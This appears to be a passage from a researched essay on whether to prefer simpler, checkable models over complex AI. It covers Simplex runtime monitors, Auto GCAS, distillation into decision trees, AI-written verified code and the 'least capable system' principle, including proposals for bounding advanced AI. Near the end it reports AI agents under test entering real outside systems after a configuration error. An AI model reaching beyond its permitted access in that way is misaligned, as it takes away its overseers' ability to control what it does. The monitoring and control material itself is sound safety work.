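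For many machines, no short formula describes which situations are recoverable. The monitor can instead simulate the escape manoeuvre several times a second from the current position, and take over when the manoeuvre is about to stop working.

### Rescuing fighter pilots

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

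Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that predicts a collision with the ground from the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map. At the last moment, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the US Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of its Israeli division repeated these figures in December 2026, when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The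 98% figure is the developers' estimate, not a count of crashes avoided.

During development, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests resembled real emergencies, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 560 emergencies. That rate is excellent for a last resort, which only has to work when the pilot has already failed, though it would be terrible for an aircraft's main controls. But the successful pull-ups don't show how often the system pulls up unnecessarily, which could happen on any flight.

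The task also suits a simple monitor unusually well. The ground doesn't move, a map shows where it is, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A terrain map can't show other aircraft, so the developers had to build a separate system to prevent collisions in the air.

### Monitors around neural networks

In an F-16, the complex controller is usually a human pilot, but the same design works for a neural network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tests the design on a motorised pendulum that must stay upright and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner.

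The team divided one computer chip into two isolated parts. The neural network ran on one, under an ordinary operating system. The monitor and the simple controller ran on the other, so they would keep working if the network's software crashed, responded late or came under a cyberattack. For the pendulum, the team estimated a set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller would bring it back upright, and the monitor took over near the edge of that set. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for such a calculation, so the team used a safety envelope, which can limit a vehicle's speed and how close it gets to obstacles.

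In both experiments, the fallback prevented failures that the network would have caused. Nesti and colleagues also warn that switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable, and that engineers have to account for the delay when control passes from one to the other. They acknowledge that a pendulum doesn't strictly need a neural network, so the experiment shows that the monitor works but not that the network was worth adding.

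Researchers are extending the design to newer kinds of AI. In *GURU* (2026), a set of rules determines whether to accept the work of AI agents or fall back on validated engineering software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex monitor for vehicles and robots that use large language models and similar systems. The paper is a research agenda and does not test a working system.

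### What the monitor depends on

The guarantee holds only if the car can brake as hard as the monitor's formula assumes. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, it will hit the wall at about 24 km/h, even though the monitor followed the formula exactly.

The monitor must also locate the wall. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the main difficulty for driverless cars, because a monitor often can't detect other road users without machine learning. A laser scanner helps, because a short program can use its readings to detect something solid ahead without identifying it. But that program can't predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing the trust placed in any one network by combining different methods and adding further layers of monitors, with conventionally engineered ones at the bottom.

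A monitor that receives bad data can be worse than no monitor. On the 737 MAX, for example, a faulty sensor led the flight-control software MCAS to override the pilots.

The simple component also needs a safe action to fall back on. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop, an aeroplane can fly in circles and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. These actions are not always safe, since a car might stop on a level crossing. Some medical devices have a fallback too. Sha describes a pump that gives patients morphine after surgery when they press a button. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the button safely, but a pump that stops at a fixed dose prevents an overdose, although it leaves some patients in pain.

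Decisions about bail or credit usually have no such fallback. In bail decisions, for example, detaining a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one both do serious damage. The defendant's file also contains nothing comparable to the distance from a wall. A monitor can enforce a rule such as "refer every predicted refusal to a person", but it can't calculate whether the decision is still recoverable.

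A cautious monitor can also make the car brake unnecessarily. If engineers design the monitor for an icy road, where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the distance needed at 20 metres per second rises from about 54 metres to 98. On a dry road, the car would then brake for obstacles it could safely have approached. Hobbs and colleagues explain that for complicated machines, engineers may be able to prove safety in only a small part of the situations that are safe.

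One way to reduce this drawback is to change the complex controller's command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching completely to the simple controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another way, in which the simple controller passes information to the complex one so that the complex one triggers fewer unnecessary takeovers.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors mainly check for immediate dangers, not whether the vehicle can still complete its trip. A delivery robot could avoid every obstacle and still run out of power halfway. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that safety is much harder to establish when several independent controllers interact. For example, two drones could each swerve to avoid a third and hit each other.

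### Turning a network into a tree

A developer can also use a complex model to train a simpler one, a technique called distillation, and then deploy only the simpler model. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that has already learned a task.

If a tree is fitted only to recordings of what the network does, its small mistakes can lead it into situations that the network never got into, and the recordings contain no examples of what to do there. VIPER therefore lets the tree take control and records the situations the tree reaches. It looks up what the network would have done in each of them, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree, repeating the process many times.

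VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly:

weight = value of the best action − value of the worst action

If the best action is worth 10 points and the worst is worth 9.9, the choice hardly matters. If the worst is worth 0, the situation counts 100 times as much.

On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree that matched the network's perfect score. For a simplified version of the game, the team used software to check whether a small tree would ever miss the ball, and found a starting position from which it did. After the team made the paddle slightly longer, the software proved that the tree would never lose.

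The proof is about the tree, so it holds even if the network has hidden flaws. But the tree received the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers rather than an image of the screen. When the input is a camera image, distillation doesn't remove the need for a network.

### Code that comes with a proof

Current AI systems can also write conventional programs together with proofs that they are correct. A person, or sometimes the AI, first writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do. The AI then writes the program and the proof, and a separate checking program accepts or rejects the proof. People have to trust the checker and the specification, but they don't have to trust the AI, just as they didn't have to trust Sha's fast sorting program. However, a sorting program that always returned an empty list would satisfy a specification that only required the output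 to be in order.

AI models have quickly become better at writing verified programs. In May 2025 Zhe Ye and colleagues introduced VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. With one attempt at each task, the best model wrote correct code for 61% of them but a valid proof for fewer than 4%. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested models on 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models produced verified programs for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny fills in many steps of a proof automatically, whereas Lean usually needs more of them written out. On an older set of Dafny tasks that supplied the program and required only the proof, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

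These tasks were mostly short, but the method has since been applied to software that people use every day. In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported that Kim Morrison had used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. Claude also proved that compressing and then decompressing up to a gigabyte of data always returns the original.

In April, Kiran Gopinathan tested the new library with many malformed files and found two faults. One was in a part that reads archive files, which the proofs did not cover. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs. Neither fault contradicted the proofs, but either could still crash a user's program.

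For safety-critical work, the main advantage of having an AI write conventional software is that the finished product contains no neural network, so engineers can review the code, test it and trace it to its requirements like any other software. An AI could write a car's braking monitor and prove that the code follows its formula, but someone would still have to measure how well the brakes work on a wet road.

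### Passing some cases to a black box

Some researchers combine the two kinds of model by dividing the cases between them. A hybrid interpretable model uses readable rules for some people and passes the rest to a black box. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give this example from the Florida reoffending data:

1. If the defendant is 30 or older and has no prior offences, predict no reoffending.
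2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 24 to 30 and has more than five prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant is 30 or older and has one to three prior offences, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

Nobody under 24 gets a readable decision from this model. A 40-year-old can get a readable "no", but a "yes" can come only from the random forest. The people with the most reason to contest a prediction therefore often can't see how the model reached it.

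Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured how unevenly such models distribute readable decisions across groups. They calculated the share of people in each group whose decisions came from the rules, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. If the rules decide 60% of cases for older defendants and 20% for younger ones, the gap is 40 percentage points. They tested four methods on three datasets, comparing groups by age, gender and race.

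The gaps were usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three-quarters of all cases. In some models the gap approached 100 percentage points, so nearly everyone in one group got a readable decision and nearly everyone in another got a black-box decision. On the Florida data, one method generally gave readable decisions to African-American defendants less often than to defendants in other racial groups. Equally accurate models also often gave readable decisions to different individuals, which makes the allocation partly arbitrary.

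The gaps are fairly easy to reduce. The team changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a gap of more than five points in the training data. The gaps on new cases shrank substantially, while accuracy hardly changed. For one method, among models that used the rules for most cases, tightening the limit from 25 points to five also reduced the difference between men and women in the share of actual reoffenders identified, from about 25 points to 18. The change did not make the choice of individuals less arbitrary.

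A court may not need the black box for the Florida data, since the CORELS rule lists were as accurate as random forests on it. A hybrid makes more sense where the black box is clearly better on the cases it receives, which an organisation can test by comparing both models on those cases alone.

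## What does the simpler method cost, and what does it save?

A simpler method is usually somewhat less accurate and takes more expert time, but it needs less computing, is easier to check and can make its user less dependent on a supplier. An organisation can measure the lost accuracy before it chooses a method, but the main safety benefit, a lower chance of a serious hidden fault, is much harder to measure.

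### Accuracy, expert time and long searches

The accuracy lost by choosing a simpler method varies widely. In the heart-attack survey, the explainable boosting machine lost almost none, while in the credit benchmark, logistic regression scored 0.050 AUC below the best foundation model. The gap can be larger when data are scarce and the model has to predict a quantity. When Baesens and colleagues cut four datasets on defaulted loans to 130 loans each, TabPFN-3 explained 45% of the variation in lenders' losses, compared with 17% for linear regression.

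Experts also spend time choosing and shaping the inputs, for example by deciding where to divide age into bands. Some of this work, such as correcting Con Edison's cable records, would improve any model, so only the rest counts against the simpler method. A foundation model can save time because it needs no tuning and a lender can reuse it for several kinds of loan.

Choosing among readable models also takes time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tried to use a data table's properties, such as its size and how much its classes overlap, to predict which readable method would do best on it. This worked for most pairs of methods on the 137 tables with numerical outcomes, but rarely on the 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, so an analyst has to try several methods on those.

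Billa and colleagues also measured a training-time penalty, which they call an "interpretability tax". A program that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long as the standard method and produced smaller but slightly less accurate trees. The study included no deep networks, so it doesn't show that readable models take longer to train than deep networks. The penalty was also small in absolute terms, because each final training run had a limit of five minutes on one processor core. It matters mainly to someone who retrains a model very often.

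### Gaming and trade secrets

People can game a rule once they know it. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could receive social welfare. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that when local officials received the formula, a sharp jump in the number of households appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were involved. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

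*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) reports an experiment in Kenya that tested how disclosing a prediction formula affects its performance. A smartphone app recorded how people used their phones and paid them if a formula guessed from that data that they had, for example, a high income. Some digital lenders set credit limits from similar data. Standard formulas performed 23% worse when people were shown them.

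In the researchers' model, people change each behaviour by

change = weight in the formula / cost of changing the behaviour

If text messages have a weight of 6, a person sends three more when the cost is 2, but only one more when the cost is 6. If everyone changed their behaviour equally, it would do no harm, because the formula could subtract the change. But people who described themselves as tech-savvy found it easier to change their behaviour, so the formula partly rewarded people for being skilled with a phone.

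The researchers also trained formulas that allowed for these costs in advance, and disclosure made those perform only 9.3% worse. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to fake than simple ones, such as average call length. A short formula built from simple measures may therefore be easier to game. But every formula in this comparison was linear, so the experiment measured the effect of disclosure rather than of simplicity. In theory, complexity may not help at all, since *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves that for any non-linear rule, some linear rule guarantees the decision-maker a result at least as good.

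Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The inputs are loose substitutes for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. People can change the inputs that the disclosure reveals.
3. Changing them is worth the cost.
4. The change improves a person's score without making that person more eligible in fact.

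The three-rule CORELS list fails the second condition, because defendants can't change their age or past offences. A credit score can fail the fourth, because an applicant who pays off debts to raise it may really be a safer borrower. A poverty score that counts possessions can meet all four. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning them by 16% in a later survey.

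Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent gaming. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who organised online to game the company's system, forcing Uber to keep changing it.

Publishing a formula also lets competitors copy it, which takes minutes for a six-line scorecard. Cofone and Strandburg accept this as a reason for secrecy only if the developer could not otherwise recover its investment. If a government agency orders a custom system, the contract already pays for the development. The case for secrecy is stronger for a product sold to many customers, such as COMPAS. Even then, the seller could publish error rates for each group without revealing the formula, or show the formula only to an auditor.

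### Computing, suppliers and validation

Computing time is the easiest saving to measure. In the heart-attack survey, the explainable boosting machine scored everyone almost instantly, while a foundation model took many minutes. Faults can be quicker to correct. For example, removing the asthma pattern from an additive model means editing one term. Simple systems can also be cheaper to certify.

Baesens and colleagues warn that lenders who rely on an outside foundation model may face licence fees, high running costs and unexpected changes in price or access. The supplier may also update the model's weights or software, which can change its predictions even if the lender changes nothing. The lender must then decide whether to validate the model again. If many lenders use the same few models, they share the same weaknesses.

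A lender also has more to validate with a pretrained network than with a scorecard. It has to examine the network, the past loans it gives the network as examples, and how well the two work together on its own customers. A scorecard is one formula, which stays the same until someone edits it. Shared models could offset some of the extra work, because one organisation could test a model's general properties and others could reuse the results.

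A simple model doesn't free its users from a supplier that keeps the formula secret, as equivant does with COMPAS.

### Fifteen patients

Suppose a hospital will assess 10,000 patients, of whom 500 will deteriorate, and its staff can respond to 2,000 alerts. A simple model finds 400 of the 500 (80%) and a complex one finds 415 (83%), so choosing the simple model means missing 15 more patients.

Either model might also contain a serious fault that tests don't reveal, like the asthma pattern. Suppose such a fault would make the model miss another 300 patients. If experts can read the simple model and correct what they find, its chance of having such a fault might be 3%, compared with 8% for the complex model. On average, the simple model would then miss 0.05 × 300 = 15 fewer patients because of such faults, so the two models would miss the same number overall.

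In general, the simple model misses fewer patients on average if

d × M > E × g

Here d is the reduction in the chance of a serious hidden fault, M is the number of patients such a fault would miss, E is the number of patients who will deteriorate, and g is the difference in the share of them that the models find. The table changes one number at a time:

| Change to the example | Extra patients missed through lower accuracy | Patients saved by inspection, on average | Better model |
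|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | Equal |
| The complex model finds 81%, not 83% | 5 | 15 | Simple |
| The complex model finds 86% | 30 | 15 | Complex |
| Inspection cuts the chance of a fault by 2 points | 15 | 6 | Complex |
| Inspection cuts it by 10 points | 15 | 30 | Simple |
| A fault would miss 100 patients | 15 | 5 | Complex |
| Staff would notice the fault after 1,000 patients | 15 | 1.5 | Complex |

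The last row is based on a fault that causes the model to miss patients at a steady rate, so it would miss 30 before staff noticed. Good monitoring after release therefore weakens the case for the simple model, because monitoring limits the damage from a fault, but the difference in accuracy lasts as long as the hospital uses the simple model.

The condition often doesn't depend on E, the number of patients who deteriorate. If a fault would miss a fixed share m of them, then M = m × E, and the condition becomes d × m > g. In the example, d × m = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03.

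At break-even, the complex model usually finds 15 more patients but is more likely to miss 300. A hospital that especially wants to avoid a disaster could reasonably choose the simple model.

### Net benefit

The example counts missed patients but not false alarms. Decision-curve analysis combines the two in one measure, called net benefit:

net benefit = correct alerts / n − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t)

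Here n is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which an alert is worthwhile. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that t expresses how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary intervention. With t = 10%, the last fraction is 1/9, so a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose that at this threshold each model raises the 2,000 alerts in the example. The simple model has 400 correct and 1,600 false alerts, for a net benefit of 0.0222. The complex model has 415 correct and 1,585 false alerts, for a net benefit of 0.0239. The difference is equivalent to finding about 17 more patients in 10,000 with no extra false alerts. The complex model finds 15 more patients, and its 15 fewer false alerts are equivalent to finding nearly two more.

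A difference in AUC isn't enough to choose between the methods, because AUC doesn't depend on t or calibration. Vickers and colleagues cite a real prostate-cancer model that had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because the model underestimated the risk. A lender could have the same problem with TabPFN-3, which predicted too few defaults.

Net benefit can also account for the burden of using a model. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the model's net benefit. Suppose the complex model needs an extra blood test, and doctors would accept at most 500 such tests to find one case. Subtracting 1/500 = 0.0020 more than cancels the complex model's advantage of 0.0017, so the simple model has the higher net benefit.

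However, net benefit doesn't account for hidden faults. Researchers calculate it from past patients, so a model with the asthma pattern could still score well. Anyone choosing between models has to weigh the chance of such a fault separately.

### Measurements and guesses

A hospital can measure the difference in accuracy on its own past patients and the computing time on its own machines. The loss from disclosure is less certain outside the settings where researchers have studied it, such as the app in Kenya. Baesens and colleagues discuss the costs of depending on a supplier but don't estimate them. The expert time needed depends on the state of the data.

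The five-point reduction in hidden faults is a guess made for the example. It is the share of models that contain a serious fault that tests miss, multiplied by the share of those faults that people find by reading the model. If readers find half of the faults, the reduction is five points when one model in ten has such a fault, but only one point when one in fifty does.

Experts found such faults in the pneumonia project, but one project can't show how common they are. Verifiers found counterexamples in 47 of 186 checks on the collision-avoidance networks. That failure rate applies only to specific properties of research networks, and the competition did not run the same checks on simple models. A count of faults found after release would be too low, because it would leave out those nobody has noticed.

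An organisation could estimate how many faults readers find by planting some in a model and asking experts to look for them. It should not assume that the experts will find most of them, since people in the apartment-price experiments often overlooked an obvious error even when they could see the formula.

Without a reliable estimate of how much inspection reduces the chance of a fault, a hospital can still calculate how large the reduction would have to be and judge whether that is plausible. Suppose again that a fault would make the model miss 60% of the patients who deteriorate. If the complex model finds only 0.3 percentage points more of these patients, inspection has to cut the chance of a fault by half a percentage point. The early warning score eCART found 8.8 points more than the simpler NEWS, so a hospital would need strong evidence that inspection cuts the chance by about 15 points,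 or by more if it also counts the unnecessary alerts that eCART avoided.

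## Should one use the least capable system that suffices?

If two systems meet a task's requirements and perform equally well, it makes sense to choose the less capable one. It is also often reasonable to ask whoever wants the more complex system to show that it is better. But always choosing the least capable system that meets a fixed standard is usually a mistake, because a better system may prevent more harm. The exception is a task for which extra capability adds danger but little benefit.

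### Three versions of the principle

Suppose 500 of a hospital's patients will deteriorate in a year, and the hospital requires a model that finds at least 75% of them. It can choose from four models, which all raise the same number of alerts:

| Model | Share found | Patients found |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 78% | 390 |
| Additive model | 82% | 410 |
| Boosted trees | 82% | 410 |
| Neural network | 85% | 425 |

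The weakest version of the principle applies only when two systems perform equally well. Under this version, the hospital should prefer the additive model to the boosted trees, because both find 410 patients, but it is still free to buy the network.

A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the complex system. The hospital would use the additive model unless the network's supplier could show, in a fair test, that the network finds 15 more patients. Rudin's proposed ban also puts the burden on the seller. It covers only cases where an interpretable model performs equally well, but the seller of a black box would be responsible for making sure that no such model exists. Rudin suggests treating a seller who gets this wrong as guilty of a form of false advertising. She also warns that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

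The strongest version of the principle is to always use the least capable system that meets the standard. Under this rule, the hospital would use the scorecard, because its 78% exceeds the required 75%, and would find 35 fewer patients a year than with the network.

### From secure computers to advanced AI

The idea of using the least capable system that suffices comes partly from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended "economy of mechanism", which means keeping a design small and simple. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. This matters because ordinary users don't try to break in, so a security hole can go unnoticed until someone inspects the design.

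Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended "least privilege", giving each program and user only the permissions the job requires. A program that prints payslips has to read salaries but not change them, so it should have read-only access to them. A system can follow one principle and not the other. For example, a network with a billion weights that can read only one file has few privileges but is not simple.

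Chemical engineers developed a similar idea after an explosion killed 28 people at a plant in Flixborough, England, in 1974. The process converted only a little of the raw material on each pass, so the plant held a large amount of hot, flammable liquid. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, attribute the disaster mainly to a badly engineered bypass, but add that it would have been much less severe if the plant had held less liquid.

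In a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", published in 1978, Trevor Kletz, who worked on safety at the chemical company ICI, argued that designers should try to remove a hazard before adding equipment to control it. His later paper *Inherently Safer Plants* gives an example that sacrifices some performance. A plant can purify helium by passing it over very cold carbon, but the carbon can explode if the helium contains too much oxygen. Silica gel is less efficient but can't burn. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives an example from machinery, where a designer chooses a less powerful engine to limit how fast the parts can move.

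Kletz did not treat this as an absolute rule. In an article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Dennis Hendershot quotes him as saying in 1978 that he did not want to ban plants with large stocks of hazardous material. He wanted designers to make keeping stocks small one of their aims, because they had usually accepted whatever amount the design called for. Hendershot adds that some hazards can't be removed because, as with petrol, the property that makes a material dangerous also makes it useful.

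In *The Rule of Least Power*, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) similarly advise people to publish on the web in the least powerful computer language that suits the purpose. The simplest languages only describe data. The most powerful can express any calculation a computer can do, but often the only way to find out what a program written in one will do is to run it. If a weather service publishes a table of temperatures, other people's software can average or plot them, but if it publishes a program that displays the weather, a search engine may not even be able to tell that the program is about weather.

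Mendelsohn later agreed that the rule concerned information on the web and was not advice to do everything in the least powerful way. The mathematics behind the rule applies only partly to neural networks. No method can predict what every possible program will do, but an ordinary network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so proving its properties is difficult rather than impossible.

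*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies ideas from safety engineering to machine learning and defines safety as reducing both the risk of harm and "epistemic uncertainty" about it. Risk is the average harm to expect when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when they aren't known, for example because a model will be used on patients unlike those in its training data. Ordinary training reduces average error, so it deals only with risk.

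One of Varshney's remedies is to design the hazard out, as airship builders do when they avoid hydrogen. In machine learning, this would mean using only interpretable models and excluding inputs that don't cause the outcome. Varshney accepts that such a model may be less accurate on data like its training data, but argues that it is safer because its behaviour is less uncertain. The argument applies to decisions such as diagnoses, loans and prison sentences, but not to low-stakes ones such as which news story to show first.

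The comparison with hydrogen is imperfect. An airship without hydrogen can't catch fire from its lifting gas, whoever flies it, whereas an interpretable pneumonia model keeps the asthma pattern until someone notices and removes it. The model is more like the translucent storage tanks that Kletz recommends for liquids that don't burn, because an operator can see the level without an instrument but still has to look.

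Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, proposed a version of this idea for the most powerful systems. Arbital's *Minimality principle* assumes that making the first sufficiently advanced AI slightly more powerful will also make it slightly more dangerous. The AI should therefore carry out only the least dangerous plan that stops later AIs from destroying the world. "Least dangerous" here refers to the AI's thinking rather than to how risky its physical actions look. For instance, designers might let the AI search for solutions within one field most of the time, and make any search across all fields rare and visible to them.

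In 2025, researchers at Convergence Analysis, an AI safety organisation, made a broader proposal called "Bounded AI". They want systems capable enough in one field to be very useful, but not capable enough in other ways to cause a catastrophe that people couldn't interrupt. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also suggest that an AI for drug research could do without knowledge of politics or society that might help it manipulate people.

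The proposal works only if developers can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. The researchers acknowledged that this is hard in some fields, including medical research and psychotherapy. They were somewhat encouraged that the language models of the time were excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, but they did not know how long this unevenness would last. If models increasingly acquire abilities together, developers will have to limit those abilities deliberately.

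### What a less capable system offers

The best-supported argument for using a less capable system is that people can check it. A doctor can list every possible result of the seizure scorecard, while software can prove only limited properties of neural networks, even fairly small ones.

A simple system's behaviour in unfamiliar cases is also easier to predict, although this doesn't make it correct. For example, anyone who reads the two-input formula for apartment prices can work out in advance that it will overvalue a small apartment with three bathrooms. The owner of a deep network might discover such an error only when it happens.

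Simple systems can also make it easier to hold someone responsible. Rudin describes BreezoMeter's air-quality model, which Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when it was dangerously polluted and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders can't find out why, because the model is secret. Rudin argues that companies profit from such models without necessarily being responsible for individual mistakes. This is mainly an argument for publishing models, whether simple or complex.

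The last argument is that a system can't misuse an ability it doesn't have. A scorecard, for example, can't use an internet connection even if it is given one. Restricting a capable system's permissions gives some of the same protection, but restrictions can fail. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI agents being tested had entered real outside systems after a configuration error connected them to the internet.

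This argument matters when the alternative to a scorecard is an AI agent that can write programs, send messages and change files. It doesn't help in choosing between a scorecard and a neural network if both only calculate a patient's risk, because neither can do anything else.

### Is tested reliability enough?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that whether an AI system works should matter more in medicine than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly how lithium steadies mood.

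Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that it didn't. London therefore wants trials that compare how patients fare with AI systems and with ordinary care. He also wants regulators to limit each system to the uses it has been tested for. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence that their benefits outweigh the harm from lower accuracy.

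London also interprets the asthma case differently, arguing that the model correctly predicted who would die under existing care and that the mistake was to think it could show who needed that care. Readable models may even encourage this error, because people can mistake a pattern they understand for a cause. London is right about what went wrong, but the researchers recognised the problem because they could read the rule. A trial might have revealed the problem only after patients with asthma had been sent home and died.

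In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) replies that trial results carry over to new settings less well for models than for drugs. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the patients, cameras or labels differ. One network surpassed eye specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Other networks appeared to diagnose Covid-19 accurately from chest X-rays, but many relied on irrelevant details such as text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

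These cases are a good reason to test models locally and check for irrelevant inputs, but they are not a good reason to always use the least capable model. Simple models can also fail when used in a new place, as they did on the stroke and sepsis data. Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible for many medical uses and favours neural networks with some readable parts.

Another possible reply to London is that doctors may be more willing to act on a model they understand. If a complex model finds 83% of deteriorating patients and doctors act on 90% of its correct alerts, about 75% of those patients get help. A simple model that finds 80% would help 76% if doctors acted on 95% of its correct alerts. But there is little evidence that people act more often on models they understand, and the experiments with ordinary apartments found no such effect.

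The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) similarly questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Krishnan also thinks that people usually want interpretability for another goal, such as preventing discrimination, and can often pursue that goal directly.

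A regulator can avoid the vague word by setting a specific test, such as whether a clerk can recalculate a score by hand in five minutes. Krishnan's other point is convincing when people know what they are looking for. A hospital that wants to know whether a model misses more women than men can count the missed cases. Reading the model helps most with faults that nobody has thought to look for, such as the chest-pain pattern in the pneumonia model.

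### Deciding what is less capable and what is enough

Capability cannot be measured on a single scale. The lookup table for avoiding aircraft collisions was hundreds of times larger than the networks that replaced it, yet it was easier to check. Robie (2006) raised a similar objection to the Rule of Least Power, pointing out that some languages with little power are still complex, unpredictable and dangerous. The AIChE article stresses that a chemical process can be called inherently safer only with respect to particular hazards, because a change that reduces one hazard may increase another.

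One partial solution is to call system A less capable than system B only if B can do everything A can and more. Scorecards are then less capable than additive models, because every scorecard is also an additive model. But this definition can't rank small trees against scorecards, since each can express some rules that the other can't. People then have to decide which hazard worries them most. They might choose the model with fewer inputs if it is typing errors, or one that works on paper if it is a cyberattack.

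Someone also has to decide what is good enough. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, note that society accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year from motor vehicles but only tens from commercial aircraft. A standard based on what people already tolerate would therefore be much less strict for a driverless car than for an autopilot. Whoever sets the standard may have an interest in keeping it low. For example, a welfare agency that wants to save money could declare a crude rule sufficient, even though crude rules have done serious harm.

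Even a carefully chosen standard can lead to avoidable deaths if it stays fixed while better systems become available. In the example, the hospital would miss 35 more patients a year by using the scorecard instead of the network. It could raise its standard to 85%, but then it would be choosing the most accurate model. The scorecard may still be better if inspection prevents enough serious faults, but the hospital would need the break-even calculation to determine that, because passing the 75% standard doesn't show it.

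Finally, choosing a simple model may only move the complexity elsewhere. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn warn that when a language is too limited for the job, working around its limits can create new complexity. The difficult part of using the seizure scorecard is reading the EEG. If this took ten minutes per recording, 6,000 recordings would need 1,000 hours of skilled work. The best reply is to compare whole systems, including the staff and software that prepare the inputs. The scorecard adds almost no work if staff would read every EEG anyway, but if the hospital would have to hire them for the purpose, their time and mistakes count against the scorecard.

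### How each version holds up

Breaking ties in favour of the simpler system withstands most of these objections. It gives up little or no accuracy, so it is not the kind of preference that London criticises. But people must decide how small a difference counts as a tie, and small differences can add up. If 0.005 AUC is a tie, a hospital could move from a network to boosted trees, then to an additive model and then to a scorecard, and lose 0.015 in total. The hospital can avoid this by comparing every model with the best one. The rule's main weakness is that it settles few disputes, since a supplier can ignore it whenever the complex model's lead is slightly above the threshold for a tie.

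Placing the burden of proof on the seller of a complex system has more effect, but how much depends on what counts as proof. Nobody can try every interpretable model, so a seller can't prove that no accurate one exists. It would be more practical to require that a competent attempt to build one has failed. Sellers have little reason to try hard, so an independent team should make the attempt. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, sellers would only have to report how accurate interpretable methods were, and fear of criticism would encourage them to use those methods carefully.

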